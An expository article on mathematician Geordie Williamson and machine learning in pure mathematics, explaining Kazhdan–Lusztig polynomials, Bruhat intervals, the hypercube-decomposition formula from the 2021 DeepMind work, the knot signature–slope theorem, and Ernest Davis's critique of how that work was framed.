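# Geordie Williamson on what AI can and cannot do in mathematical research

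## Williamson's career and the mathematics behind his examples

Geordie Williamson (born 1981) is an Australian mathematician, a professor at the University of Sydney and the director of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. He works in representation theory, which studies symmetry by turning it into matrices. Since 2020 he has collaborated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on using machine learning in pure mathematics, and he has written and lectured on what mathematicians can expect from it.

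Williamson's opinions came out of a handful of experiments and have changed with the technology. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, Williamson (2023) reported that deep learning was still hard, though possible, to use in his own research. Three years later, in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Williamson (2026) found it hard not to see the current advances in AI as a turning point for mathematics.

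### A career in representation theory

Williamson finished his doctorate in 2008 and later spent five years at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn. The Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute's profile *Professor Geordie Williamson* (2022) credits him with several fundamental contributions to his field. Two of them concern the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which David Kazhdan and George Lusztig introduced in 1979 and which now appear throughout representation theory.

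Kazhdan and Lusztig conjectured that the coefficients of their polynomials are never negative. They soon proved this for a large class of cases, including all the permutations discussed below, by showing that each coefficient is the dimension of a certain geometric space, which cannot be negative. But the polynomials are defined for every Coxeter group (roughly, a group generated by reflections), and for many of these groups nobody knows a suitable space. Elias and Williamson (2012) proved the conjecture for all Coxeter groups in *The Hodge theory of Soergel bimodules*. They showed that Soergel bimodules, which are purely algebraic objects, have the key properties that the geometry would provide, even when no suitable space is known.

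His other celebrated result contradicted a conjecture. In 1980 Lusztig proposed a formula for the basic building blocks of representations in "characteristic p", where arithmetic runs modulo a prime number p. For the group of n × n matrices of determinant 1, specialists expected the formula to hold as soon as p exceeds n. Williamson (2013), in *Schubert calculus and torsion explosion*, produced many counterexamples. The formula does hold once p is large enough, but the obstruction to it, called torsion, involves primes that grow at least exponentially with n, according to *Lectures on the Geometry and Modular Representation Theory of Algebraic Groups* (2020), whereas Lusztig's conjecture implied linear growth. *On torsion in the intersection cohomology of Schubert varieties* (2015) notes that the relevant spaces have no torsion for n up to 7, so small examples did not reveal the problem.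 This experience probably makes Williamson slow to trust a pattern that rests on small cases.

Williamson returned to Australia in early 2017 and launched the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute in November 2018 (University of Sydney, *Geordie Williamson wins Australian mathematics highest honour*, 2018). The Royal Society had elected him a Fellow that May, and he was then its youngest living Fellow, according to the University of Sydney's *Professor Geordie Williamson elected Fellow of the Royal Society* (2018). The Society also admitted Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind and later a Nobel laureate in chemistry, that year. *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026), an article in the magazine Plus, quotes Williamson describing their conversation at the induction as "one of the most inspiring conversations of my life". Williamson began working with DeepMind two years later, which led to a paper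 in Nature in 2021.

Until then computers had played little part in his research, although he had loved them as a child. Thomas quotes him as being "consistently surprised over the last 20 years about how unhelpful computers were". One reason was that representation theory turns symmetries into matrices, and the matrices he cared about were often too large for any machine. In *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI*, the abstract of a talk at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, Williamson (2026) writes that in some examples he had the opposite problem, because he could compute too much and had no idea where in the output to look. Drawing the output in a readable way was often impossible, or took many weeks of careful programming.

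Machine learning bears differently on these two problems. A faster machine or a better algorithm might help with a matrix that is too large. Someone with too much correct output needs a hint about which part of it matters, and the first help Williamson got from a neural network was of this kind. Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials are a good example of the second problem, since a computer with enough memory can produce billions of them.

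### Permutations and the Bruhat graph

A permutation is a reordering of the numbers 1 to n. For example, 231 is the permutation that puts 2 first, 3 second and 1 third. The n! permutations of these numbers form the symmetric group S_n. A transposition is a permutation that swaps two numbers and leaves the rest in place.

The length ℓ(x) of a permutation x is the number of pairs of numbers in its string where the larger is to the left of the smaller. So ℓ(123) = 0, ℓ(231) = 2 (the pairs 2, 1 and 3, 1) and ℓ(321) = 3.

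The Bruhat graph has one point for each permutation. An arrow joins two permutations if swapping two numbers turns one into the other, and it points to the one with the greater length. A swap always changes the length by an odd number, so the two lengths always differ. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2021), the mathematical companion to the Nature paper, counts from 0 instead of 1 and points the arrows downwards, which makes no difference to the mathematics.

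For n = 3 the whole graph fits in a few lines. It has six points on four levels: 123 at the bottom, then 132 and 213, then 231 and 312, and 321 at the top. Each permutation has three neighbours, because there are three ways to choose two numbers to swap, and this makes nine edges in all:

- from 123 to 132, to 213 and, in one jump across the whole picture, to 321
- from 132 to 231 and to 312
- from 213 to 231 and to 312
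- from 231 to 321, and from 312 to 321

The long edge joins 123 to 321 because any two numbers can swap places, however far apart they are. Each permutation of n numbers therefore has n(n−1)/2 neighbours. S_4 has 24 points and 72 edges, and S_10 has 3,628,800 points with 45 edges at each, far too many to take in from a drawing.

The arrows define an order on the permutations, called the Bruhat order, in which x lies below y if a path of arrows leads from x to y. The Bruhat interval between x and y consists of every permutation on any such path, including x and y, together with the arrows among them. For example, 231 and 312 lie between 132 and 321. No arrow joins 132 to 321 directly, so this interval is a square.

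A square is a hypercube of dimension 2, and an ordinary cube is a hypercube of dimension 3. In general, a hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, one for each subset of a set of d things. An edge joins two subsets if adding one element to one of them gives the other, so each corner has d neighbours. Most small Bruhat intervals are hypercubes. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, reports that about 93 per cent of the intervals of S_7 whose ends differ by 3 in length are ordinary cubes. It also points to a first surprise in S_4, where the interval from 1324 to 4231 is a hypercube of dimension 4 and contains 16 of the 24 permutations.

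### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. Related structures such as Lie algebras also have representations. Some representations are easy to write down but break into smaller pieces. Representations that cannot be broken up further are called simple, and they are hard to describe. Much of the subject is working out which simple representations a given representation contains, and how many times each one occurs.

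Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials answer this question in many important settings. Each pair of permutations x and y has a polynomial P_{x,y} in one variable q, with whole-number coefficients, and setting q = 1 gives a count. In the case Kazhdan and Lusztig had in mind, the count is the number of times a certain simple piece occurs in a certain standard representation, so the polynomial 1 means that the piece occurs once and 1 + q means that it occurs twice. They conjectured this in 1979, and two pairs of mathematicians proved it in 1981.

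The definition is much less friendly than the use. It runs through the Hecke algebra, which has a basis element T_w for each permutation w and imitates the multiplication of permutations with q as an extra ingredient. If s swaps two neighbouring numbers, then T_s times T_s equals (q − 1)T_s + q. At q = 1 this says only that doing the same swap twice changes nothing. The algebra also has a mirror operation, which replaces q by 1/q and each T_s by its inverse. Kazhdan and Lusztig showed that for every y there is exactly one sum

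q^(−ℓ(y)/2) × (the sum of P_{x,y}(q) · T_x over all x from the identity up to y)

that the mirror operation leaves alone, provided that P_{y,y} is 1 and that for x strictly below y the degree of P_{x,y} is at most (ℓ(y) − ℓ(x) − 1)/2. The coefficients P_{x,y} in this sum are the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. For S_2, which has only the permutations 12 and 21, the sum for y = 21 is q^(−1/2)(T_12 + T_21), and all the polynomials are 1.

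To calculate them, one starts at the identity permutation and works outwards. Each step may use any of the earlier results, so the work is tedious by hand but routine for a computer.

In S_3 the polynomial is 1 for every pair with x below y. Blundell and colleagues explain that P_{x,y} equals 1 exactly when every point of the interval between x and y has the same number of edges, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The square between 132 and 321 and the whole of S_3 both satisfy this condition, since each point has two edges in the square and three in S_3.

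The first failures come in S_4. Take the interval from 1324 (length 1) to 3412 (length 4). Four permutations lie just above the bottom (3124, 2314, 1423 and 1342), and four more lie just below the top (1432, 2413, 3142 and 3214). Each of the lower four has edges to exactly two of the upper four. The bottom and the top therefore have four edges each, while the eight permutations in the middle have only three each, so the polynomial cannot be 1. By the rule about degrees, its degree is at most (4 − 1 − 1)/2 = 1. The constant term is always 1 when x lies below y, so the polynomial must be 1 plus some multiple of q, and is in fact 1 + q.

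Blundell and colleagues give a second example, the interval from 2143 to 4231. Its permutations differ, but its unlabelled graph is the same ten-point figure, and its polynomial is again 1 + q.

### Neural networks

In Williamson's experiments, a neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The name comes from an analogy with nerve cells, which Williamson warns in his 2023 essay is a metaphor at best. In his description, the input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies this list by a matrix and adds a second list, giving a new list that may have a different length. A simple non-linear function is then applied to each number, usually max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. Each later layer repeats these steps with its own matrix, until a last matrix produces the output. The parameters are the entries of the matrices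 and of the lists that the layers add.

Without the non-linear step, stacking layers would be pointless, because two such matrix steps in a row amount to a single one. With it, even a tiny network can compute a function whose graph is not a straight line. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is the absolute value of x, whose graph has a corner. Larger networks of this type divide the space of possible inputs into many flat-sided regions and apply a different linear rule in each.

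Suppose a network has to recognise a handwritten digit in an image of 28 × 28 pixels. The input is a list of 784 grey values, and the output is ten probabilities, one for each digit. A network with a single intermediate layer of 500 numbers already has 397,510 parameters, too many to set by hand. Training sets them using a collection of examples with known answers, a loss, and a way of making the loss smaller.

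The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, for instance the average of the squared errors. At the start the parameters are random and the loss is high. Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change if each parameter grew slightly, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose the network is the function wx, with one parameter w that starts at 0, and the only training example pairs the input 1 with the output 2. The loss is (w − 2)², which is 4 at the start, and its slope there is −4. A step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56; the next step moves w to 0.72 and lowers the loss to about 1.64. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step, because using every example each time would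 take too long.

A low loss on the training examples does not prove much, since a network with enough parameters can fit them closely and still fail on others. Experimenters therefore hold some examples back. They use one set, the validation data, to check progress during training, and often keep another, the test data, for a final measurement on cases that played no part in it. Networks often do well on unseen cases even when they have enough parameters to fit the training set without learning a general rule, and researchers are still studying why. For a mathematician, success on unseen cases suggests that some rule connects input and output, but it does not prove that one exists, and any such rule cannot be read directly from the parameters.

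Williamson points out in his 2026 notes that "neural network" can mean either the whole family of functions that the parameters describe, as when one trains a network, or the single function that training produces. The layout of a network also varies with the type of data. Graph neural networks take graphs as input, and transformers, the type behind today's language models, take sequences such as text.

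The Bruhat graph and the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial seemed to Williamson a promising pair for such a method. The graph is complicated but easy to define, and the polynomial is simple despite its complicated definition. In his 2023 essay, Williamson cautiously compares this to the classic use of neural networks to classify photographs, where the input is thousands of pixels and the output is a short judgement such as "it's a cat".

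## Predicting Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials from graphs

The ten-point figure appears twice in S_4, both times with the polynomial 1 + q. This is an instance of the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which George Lusztig, around 1983, and Matthew Dyer, in 1987, proposed independently. They conjectured that P_{x,y} depends only on the shape of the interval between x and y. If one can match the points of two intervals so that arrows correspond to arrows, the intervals should have the same polynomial.

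The definition of the polynomials gives no reason to expect the conjecture to be true. Calculations in the Hecke algebra depend on which permutation is which, and the usual calculation of P_{x,y} may use polynomials for permutations outside the interval. If the conjecture is true, the unlabelled graph is enough to determine P_{x,y}. Mathematicians had proved some special cases by 2021. Blundell and colleagues single out the case of lower intervals, which start at the identity permutation. Francesco Brenti, Fabrizio Caselli and Mario Marietti proved that case in 2006. But the conjecture is only that some rule gives the polynomial from the graph, and it does not specify the rule.

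A neural network can approximate a rule that nobody has written down if there are enough examples of it, and here there were plenty. The problem was also promising because it paired a complicated graph with a short polynomial, and Thomas quotes Williamson as saying that networks are meant to be good at "distilling complicated structure into some kind of judgement". In his 2023 essay, Williamson similarly suggests considering deep learning when a problem is difficult because the input has many dimensions, not because the function itself is intricate. It was not clear in advance whether the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial was a function of this kind.

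### The procedure of the Nature paper

The 2021 Nature paper, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* by Davies, Veličković and colleagues, presents the work as one application of a general procedure. It starts from a type of mathematical object that has two different descriptions, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians suspect that one description determines the other, at least in part.
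2. They generate many examples and compute both descriptions for each.
3. They train a neural network to predict one description from the other.
4. They check whether it does better than chance on examples it was not trained on. If it does, there is probably a relation to find.
5. They work out which parts of the input the predictions depend on most.
6. With this hint they form a precise conjecture, and often return to an earlier step to test it.
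7. They prove the conjecture, or find a counterexample and revise it.

Machine learning is used only in steps 3 to 5. Mathematicians form the initial suspicion and prove the result at the end, and conventional software generates the data. A poor result at step 4 is hard to interpret, because a network can fail to learn a relation that exists.

In the Kazhdan–Lusztig case, the object is a pair of permutations x and y. Its two descriptions are the unlabelled graph of the interval between x and y, and the polynomial P_{x,y}. The same paper also applied the procedure to knots.

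### Training the network

The team used a graph neural network, which keeps a short list of numbers at every point of the graph. In each propagation step, every point combines its own list with those of its neighbours to make a new one. The network uses the same matrices for this at every point, so it can handle graphs of any size. After the last step, it pools the lists from all the points, and a final layer turns the result into the output. Renaming the points does not change the output, as the conjecture requires of the rule.

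A hand calculation shows how such a network could detect when the polynomial is 1. Suppose every point starts with the number 1, and one propagation step replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each point then holds its number of edges. In the square between 132 and 321, this is 2 at every point. In the ten-point figure, it is 4 at the bottom and the top and 3 at the other eight points. The polynomial is 1 exactly when all points have the same number of edges, so one step is enough to separate the intervals with polynomial 1 from the rest, but predicting the other polynomials is harder.

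Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gives the numbers that follow in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a critical review of the Nature paper. The network was comparatively shallow, with four propagation steps. After four steps, the list at a point depends only on what lies within four edges of it, but some permutations in S_9 are eight swaps apart. The team arranged the steps to resemble known ways of calculating the polynomials from labelled intervals, rather than using an existing design.

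The training set had 24,000 examples. Davis writes that some of the graphs had 9! = 362,880 points, but within S_9 only the graph of the whole group is that large, and its polynomial is 1, so this figure is better read as a maximum than as a typical size. The polynomials had degree at most four, and their constant term is always 1, which leaves four coefficients to predict.

On whole intervals, the network's accuracy ranged from 63 to 98 per cent, depending on the coefficient. These percentages are hard to judge because Davis gives no figure for the accuracy of guessing. In S_4, for example, all but four intervals have the polynomial 1, so a function that always returned 1 would score very well. Davis describes the result of this stage as some encouragement that the graph determines the polynomial, and I would not treat it as stronger evidence than that.

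Comparing different inputs was more informative. The team tried several ways of presenting the interval to the network, and a particular subgraph, which earlier mathematical work had suggested, gave much better predictions. Accuracy now ranged from 95.6 to 99 per cent. Davis puts the new error rate at about one fortieth of the old one, but that could at best describe a single coefficient whose accuracy rose from 63 to about 99 per cent. The worst error among the four coefficients fell from 37 to 4.4 per cent, roughly a factor of eight. That is still a large gain from discarding most of the input, and it suggested that the rest might be enough to calculate the polynomial.

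Williamson says this is one of the experiments that need little computing power. Thomas quotes him describing them as the kind "that you can easily do on a laptop".

### Finding the edges that matter

The trained network made accurate predictions but did not provide a formula, so the team used saliency analysis to find out what the predictions depended on. This method uses derivatives, as training does, but it keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the output changes when each input changes. Suppose training has produced the function max(0, 3a + 0.1b), and take the input a = 1, b = 1. The derivative is 3 with respect to a and 0.1 with respect to b, so near this input a matters thirty times as much as b. For a network that takes a graph as input, the same calculation ranks the parts of the graph by how much they affect the output.

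Such a ranking describes the trained network rather than the mathematics. The network may rely on a feature that just happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data, so the ranking is a hint about where to look.

The hint was clear here, and by Davis's account the team had not anticipated it. The edges that mattered most were those the Nature paper calls extremal reflections. In the resulting formula, these are the edges that swap 1, the smallest number, with another number. In S_9 each permutation has 36 neighbours, only 8 of which come from swaps involving 1. The network's input was the graph without the permutations, but the mathematicians had these labels and could look up which swap each important edge stood for.

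### Hypercube decompositions

Deleting all the edges that swap 1 with another number splits an interval into pieces, and within each piece 1 stays in the same position. Only the other n − 1 numbers move in L, the piece that contains the bottom permutation x, so L is a copy of an interval in the smaller group S_{n−1}. This makes it possible to calculate polynomials for S_n from those for S_{n−1}.

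Blundell and colleagues noticed that the deleted edges fit together in an orderly way. Several of them leaving the same point of L usually form the bottom edges of a hypercube. The team turned this observation into a definition that does not mention permutations at all. With arrows pointing upwards, a part J of the interval from x to y is a hypercube decomposition if it satisfies three conditions:

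- J consists of everything in the interval that lies at or below some point z, where z is not y.
- Whenever J contains two adjacent edges of a square (bottom, two middle points, top), it contains the whole square.
- Take any point of J and the arrows from it to points outside J. Any group of these arrows whose upper ends are pairwise incomparable, meaning that no path of arrows leads from one to another, fits into exactly one hypercube as the edges at its bottom corner.

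The formula is easiest to state for a close relative of the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which Blundell and colleagues call its q-derivative:

∂P_{x,y} = (P_{x,y}(q) − q^(ℓ(y)−ℓ(x)) · P_{x,y}(1/q)) / (1 − q)

This contains the same information as P_{x,y}. The limit on the degree of P_{x,y} keeps the two terms in the numerator from overlapping, so one can multiply by 1 − q and read off the lower half. The theorem is that for J = L,

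∂P_{x,y} = hypercube piece + inductive piece.

The hypercube piece comes from the set E of arrows that lead from x out of J. For each non-empty subset F of E, let θ(F) be the top corner of the hypercube that F spans. If the upper ends of some arrows in F are comparable, only the highest ones count. To get the hypercube piece, one sums (q − 1)^(|F|−1) · P_{θ(F),y} over all these subsets, where |F| is the number of arrows in F, then replaces q by 1/q and multiplies by q^(ℓ(y)−ℓ(x)−1).

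To compute the inductive piece from J, one finds the unique polynomials γ_v, one for each v in J other than x, such that P_{w,y} is the sum of γ_v · P_{w,v} over all these v, for every w in J other than x. The inductive piece is then the sum of γ_v · ∂P_{x,v} over the same v. Every polynomial in these recipes belongs to a smaller interval inside the one from x to y, whereas the traditional calculation may go outside it.

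The interval from x = 1324 to y = 3412, the ten-point figure again, is small enough to work out by hand. Since x starts with 1, L consists of 1324, 1423, 1342 and 1432, which form a square.

Two arrows lead from x out of L, one to 3124 and one to 2314. They span a square whose top corner is 3214. All the polynomials P_{v,y} with v above x are 1, so the sum over subsets is 1 + 1 + (q − 1) = 1 + q. The lengths of x and y differ by 3, so replacing q by 1/q and multiplying by q² gives the hypercube piece, q + q².

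The inductive piece uses the points of L other than x, which are 1423, 1342 and 1432. Their polynomials with respect to y and with respect to 1432, the top of L, are all 1. So γ is 1 for 1432 and 0 for the other two, and the inductive piece is ∂P_{1324,1432}. Since P_{1324,1432} is 1 and the lengths of 1324 and 1432 differ by 2, this equals (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q.

The total is 1 + 2q + q². Multiplying by 1 − q gives 1 + q − q² − q³. The terms of degree at most 1 give P_{x,y} = 1 + q, which agrees with the value found earlier.

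In this example every hypercube decomposition has the same shape. Blundell and colleagues also work out the interval from 21354 to 52341, where there is more choice. They use a J that differs from L and contains everything in the interval at or below 25341, in which the 1 has moved from second place to last. The hypercube piece is q² + 2q³ + q⁴ and the inductive piece is 1 + 3q + 3q² + q³, which together give the correct polynomial, 1 + 2q + q².

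### What the team proved and what they conjectured

L is always a hypercube decomposition and always gives the right polynomial, but finding L requires knowing where the number 1 stands in each permutation. A solution to the combinatorial invariance conjecture cannot use this information. Blundell and colleagues therefore state that their formula does not solve the conjecture.

They therefore proposed the stronger statement that the formula holds for every hypercube decomposition J. This would settle combinatorial invariance for the symmetric groups. Given an unlabelled interval, one could search for any J that satisfies the three conditions, and by the theorem at least one exists. The formula would then express the polynomial in terms of smaller intervals, whose polynomials the graph already determines, so no step would require labels.

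The team supported the stronger statement with computer checks of every hypercube decomposition of every interval up to S_7, and of more than a million different intervals in S_8 and S_9. This is a lot of data, though Williamson's own counterexamples to Lusztig's 1980 proposal show that a pattern can hold for small n and fail for larger n. The formula also cannot be applied to every Coxeter group, because one interval in the symmetry group of the icosahedron, which is a Coxeter group but not a symmetric group, has no hypercube decomposition.

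The proof of the theorem is geometric. The coefficients of ∂P_{x,y} are the dimensions of the (intersection) cohomology of a certain space, which roughly means that they count its independent holes of each dimension. The choice of L cuts the space into two parts. For the interval from 1324 to 3412, the space is a product of two spheres, whose cohomology has dimensions 1, 2 and 1, giving 1 + 2q + q². One part is a single sphere, which contributes q + q². The other part shrinks onto a second sphere, which contributes 1 + q. In general, it is difficult to show that the contributions add up, and this is the missing step for an arbitrary J. The network had pointed to a set of edges, but none of this geometric argument came from it.

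Williamson and his colleagues proved the formula for L but left the combinatorial invariance conjecture open. Thomas, in her article for Plus, mistakenly writes that they proved the conjecture. She also describes the edges of the Bruhat graph as swaps of adjacent numbers. This works for three numbers if the first and last count as adjacent, but for larger n an edge may swap any two.

### The conjecture since 2021

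Mathematicians soon began to study hypercube decompositions in their own right. Gurevich and Wang connected them with parabolic recursions, which work upwards from a smaller subgroup, in *Parabolic recursions for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials and the hypercube decomposition* (2023). In the same month, Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz used an adapted version to prove combinatorial invariance in a new case, which they call elementary intervals in S_n, in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023). They worked with the R̃-polynomials, a related family that is often easier to handle. Proving combinatorial invariance for these polynomials is equivalent to proving it for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials.

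Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, studied the stronger conjecture, by then named after its five authors' initials, for intervals that start at the identity. Combinatorial invariance was already known for these intervals, so they examined whether every hypercube decomposition gives the right polynomial.

Brenti and Marietti had proposed a formula for R-polynomials in terms of "shortcuts" through a hypercube decomposition. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) built on this idea and reduced the problem for symmetric groups to a conjecture about graphs that does not involve Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) continues this work. It still counts combinatorial invariance among the most intriguing open problems in the field. It also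 acknowledges that the hypercube approach originated in machine learning and calls the approach very promising.

Other partial results rely less on hypercubes. *Shape and class of Bruhat Intervals* (2025) gives a cleaner proof of the conjecture for many intervals in the infinite Coxeter group Ã_2. Two of its authors and David Plaza had already proved the full conjecture for this group. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026), by Barkley, Gaetz and Thomas Lam, proves that the coefficient of q depends only on simple combinatorial data, as Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* explains. For the interval from 1324 to 3412, these data determine the whole polynomial, since the constant term is always 1, but polynomials of higher degree have other coefficients that the result does not cover.

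A different approach studies paths through the Bruhat graph. When a path goes from u to w and then to v, the middle point w has a natural partner, and replacing w by its partner is called a flip. A flipclass is a set of paths that can be turned into each other by flips. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups*, Esposito, Marietti and Stella (2025) used flipclasses to show that the graph determines the coefficients of the R̃-polynomials up to q⁷ for symmetric groups and up to q⁶ for the wider class of Weyl groups.

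Their method leads to another conjecture, stronger than combinatorial invariance. It concerns the number of paths in a flipclass along which the labels increase, where each arrow is labelled with its swap and the swaps are put in a suitable order. For the groups in question, this number does not depend on the order chosen, and the conjecture is that it depends only on the shape of the flipclass. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, proved a first substantial case by showing that the shape determines whether the number is exactly one. They disclose that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested one of the paper's theorems and its proof. This is a much larger contribution than that of the 2021 network, which indicated some edges worth looking at.

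Caselli and Marietti (2026) obtained the mathematical results in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* without AI. A special matching pairs each permutation in an interval with one directly above or below it, in a way that respects the order, and provides a recursion for the R-polynomials. Many intervals have no special matching, but Caselli and Marietti show how to enlarge some of them, using only their shape, until one exists. Their algorithm covers every interval in S_n that starts at the identity or one step above it.

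On 6 October 2026, while this paper was being finished, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing the collection in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. "Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials", number 168 in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), claims to prove the conjecture.

The release as a whole does not yet justify taking such a claim on trust. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. OpenAI warns in its notes that results without a Lean version could have issues. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more.

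In late 2026, combinatorial invariance has a claimed proof that two groups of specialists neither endorse nor dispute. Caselli and Marietti argue that their own method is of interest "regardless of the eventual status of the claimed proof". Esposito and colleagues, writing in November, refer to the manuscript only as a claimed proof of the conjecture, and they describe the flip version as unsettled. Even a correct proof would not necessarily settle the 2021 conjecture that every hypercube decomposition gives the right polynomial, because that is a stronger statement.

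## The knot theorem and the dispute over guiding intuition

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reported a result about knots as well as the work on permutations, and this one ended in a complete theorem. Williamson had no part in it. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of the University of Oxford did the mathematics with Alex Davies and Nenad Tomašev of DeepMind. The result still matters for Williamson's views because the most detailed criticism of the Nature paper is strongest on the knots.

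### Two ways of measuring a knot

A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when a knot is deformed.

The signature is an algebraic invariant. To compute it, one takes a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot and records in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface link with each other. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones, and it is always even.

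Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the knot has a natural geometry of constant negative curvature, called hyperbolic geometry. This geometry is unique, so any length or volume measured in it is an invariant of the knot. Nobody had known of a connection between these measurements and the signature.

Three of the measurements turned out to matter. They come from thickening the knot into a tube until the tube touches itself. In the hyperbolic geometry, the surface of this tube is flat and can be cut open into a parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram is the meridian, which goes once around the tube, and the other is the longitude, which runs along the knot. If the longitude lies on the real axis of the complex plane, its length is a positive number λ, and the meridian is a complex number μ. The three measurements are λ and the real and imaginary parts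 of μ.

### From a prediction to a theorem

The team used about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and roughly a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. Conventional software computed the signature and about a dozen geometric quantities for each knot. The network had three intermediate layers of 300 numbers each and about 190,000 parameters, and it had to choose the right signature from the values that occur. It was right for 78 per cent of the knots held back from training, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and its answer was never off by more than 2.

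Saliency analysis then ranked the inputs by how much a small change in each affected the loss. λ and the two parts of μ had the largest effects, and a new network given only these three numbers did as well as the original.

The next step was human. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a quantity they named the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

If you start at a point on the meridian and walk along the tube at right angles to it, then by the time you meet the meridian again, you have gone along one longitude minus some number of meridians. Geometrically, the slope is this number, which need not be whole. It is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle and large if the parallelogram leans far over.

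Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. The stevedore knot has six crossings, with λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i, so its slope is about 1.83, and its signature is 0. The twelve-crossing knot 12a52 has slope −18.6 and signature −8. In both cases the signature is roughly half the slope. Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives 0 for the stevedore knot, which is correct, and −10 for 12a52, which is off by 2, as the network's own mistakes were. A linear model using only the slope also reached 78 per cent, so the slope contained everything the large network had extracted about the signature.

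The team first conjectured that the gap between the two sides is at most proportional to the volume of the space around the knot, apart from a constant. In symbols, with σ for the signature,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂

Several large collections of knots supported this, but it is false. The team built some 36,000 knots from braids to look for counterexamples, and found them.

Adding twists to a knot can produce counterexamples to the conjecture. The construction starts with a suitable hyperbolic knot and adds q full twists to three strands that run side by side in the same direction. Davies, Juhász and colleagues prove that for large q the slope is then −9q and the signature σ is −4q, up to a bounded error. So 2σ − slope is about −8q + 9q = q, which grows without limit, while the volume stays below a fixed bound. The conjecture therefore fails for every choice of constants. Random sampling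 is unlikely to produce knots with so much twisting in one place.

The theorem they finally proved contains one more quantity, the injectivity radius. This is the largest radius at which a ball around any point outside the tube does not run into itself. For some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

In the twisted examples the injectivity radius shrinks as q grows, which loosens the bound enough to allow the gap. The data show that c must be at least 0.2339, and the team conjecture that 0.3 is enough. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with a correction to the slope for certain short closed curves that link the knot an odd number of times.

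The proof constructs a surface with the knot as its edge. It cuts the space around the knot into tetrahedra, whose number is at most a constant times volume / (injectivity radius)³. Inside them it builds a fairly simple surface whose edge winds around the tube around the knot n times, where n is the even number nearest to the slope. By a formula that Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland published in 1978, σ equals n/2 plus the signature of a matrix attached to the surface. The number of tetrahedra limits the size of this matrix, and therefore the difference between σ and n/2.

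Another pattern in the data failed in a similar way. In a plot, the signature appeared to have the same sign as the real part of μ, which is also the sign of the slope, whenever the signature was large compared with the square root of the volume. But the team produced knots with slope about 4q and signature about −2q by twisting two groups of strands in opposite directions. They now conjecture only that the signs agree for almost all knots whose signature is large in this sense.

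Knot theorists took the result seriously. TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) reports that Mark Brittenham of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln told Nature that the result pointed to something fundamental that the field had yet to understand. The disagreement was over how much credit the network deserved.

### Davis's review

Ernest Davis's review is dated 10 December 2021, nine days after the Nature paper appeared. Davis assumes that the paper describes the use of the network accurately, does not judge the value of the theorems, and says that he is no expert in knot theory or representation theory. He objects to how the paper frames its results, and even more to press reports that AI could now suggest and prove theorems. He points out that AI did neither in these projects.

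He argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knots. Deep learning works best when there are very many inputs, such as pixels, and no small group of them determines the answer. Here there were about twelve inputs, only three of them mattered, and a short formula related those three to the signature. He finds it hard to see why anyone would choose a network with 200,000 parameters for this. He thinks the software that computed the invariants was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network.

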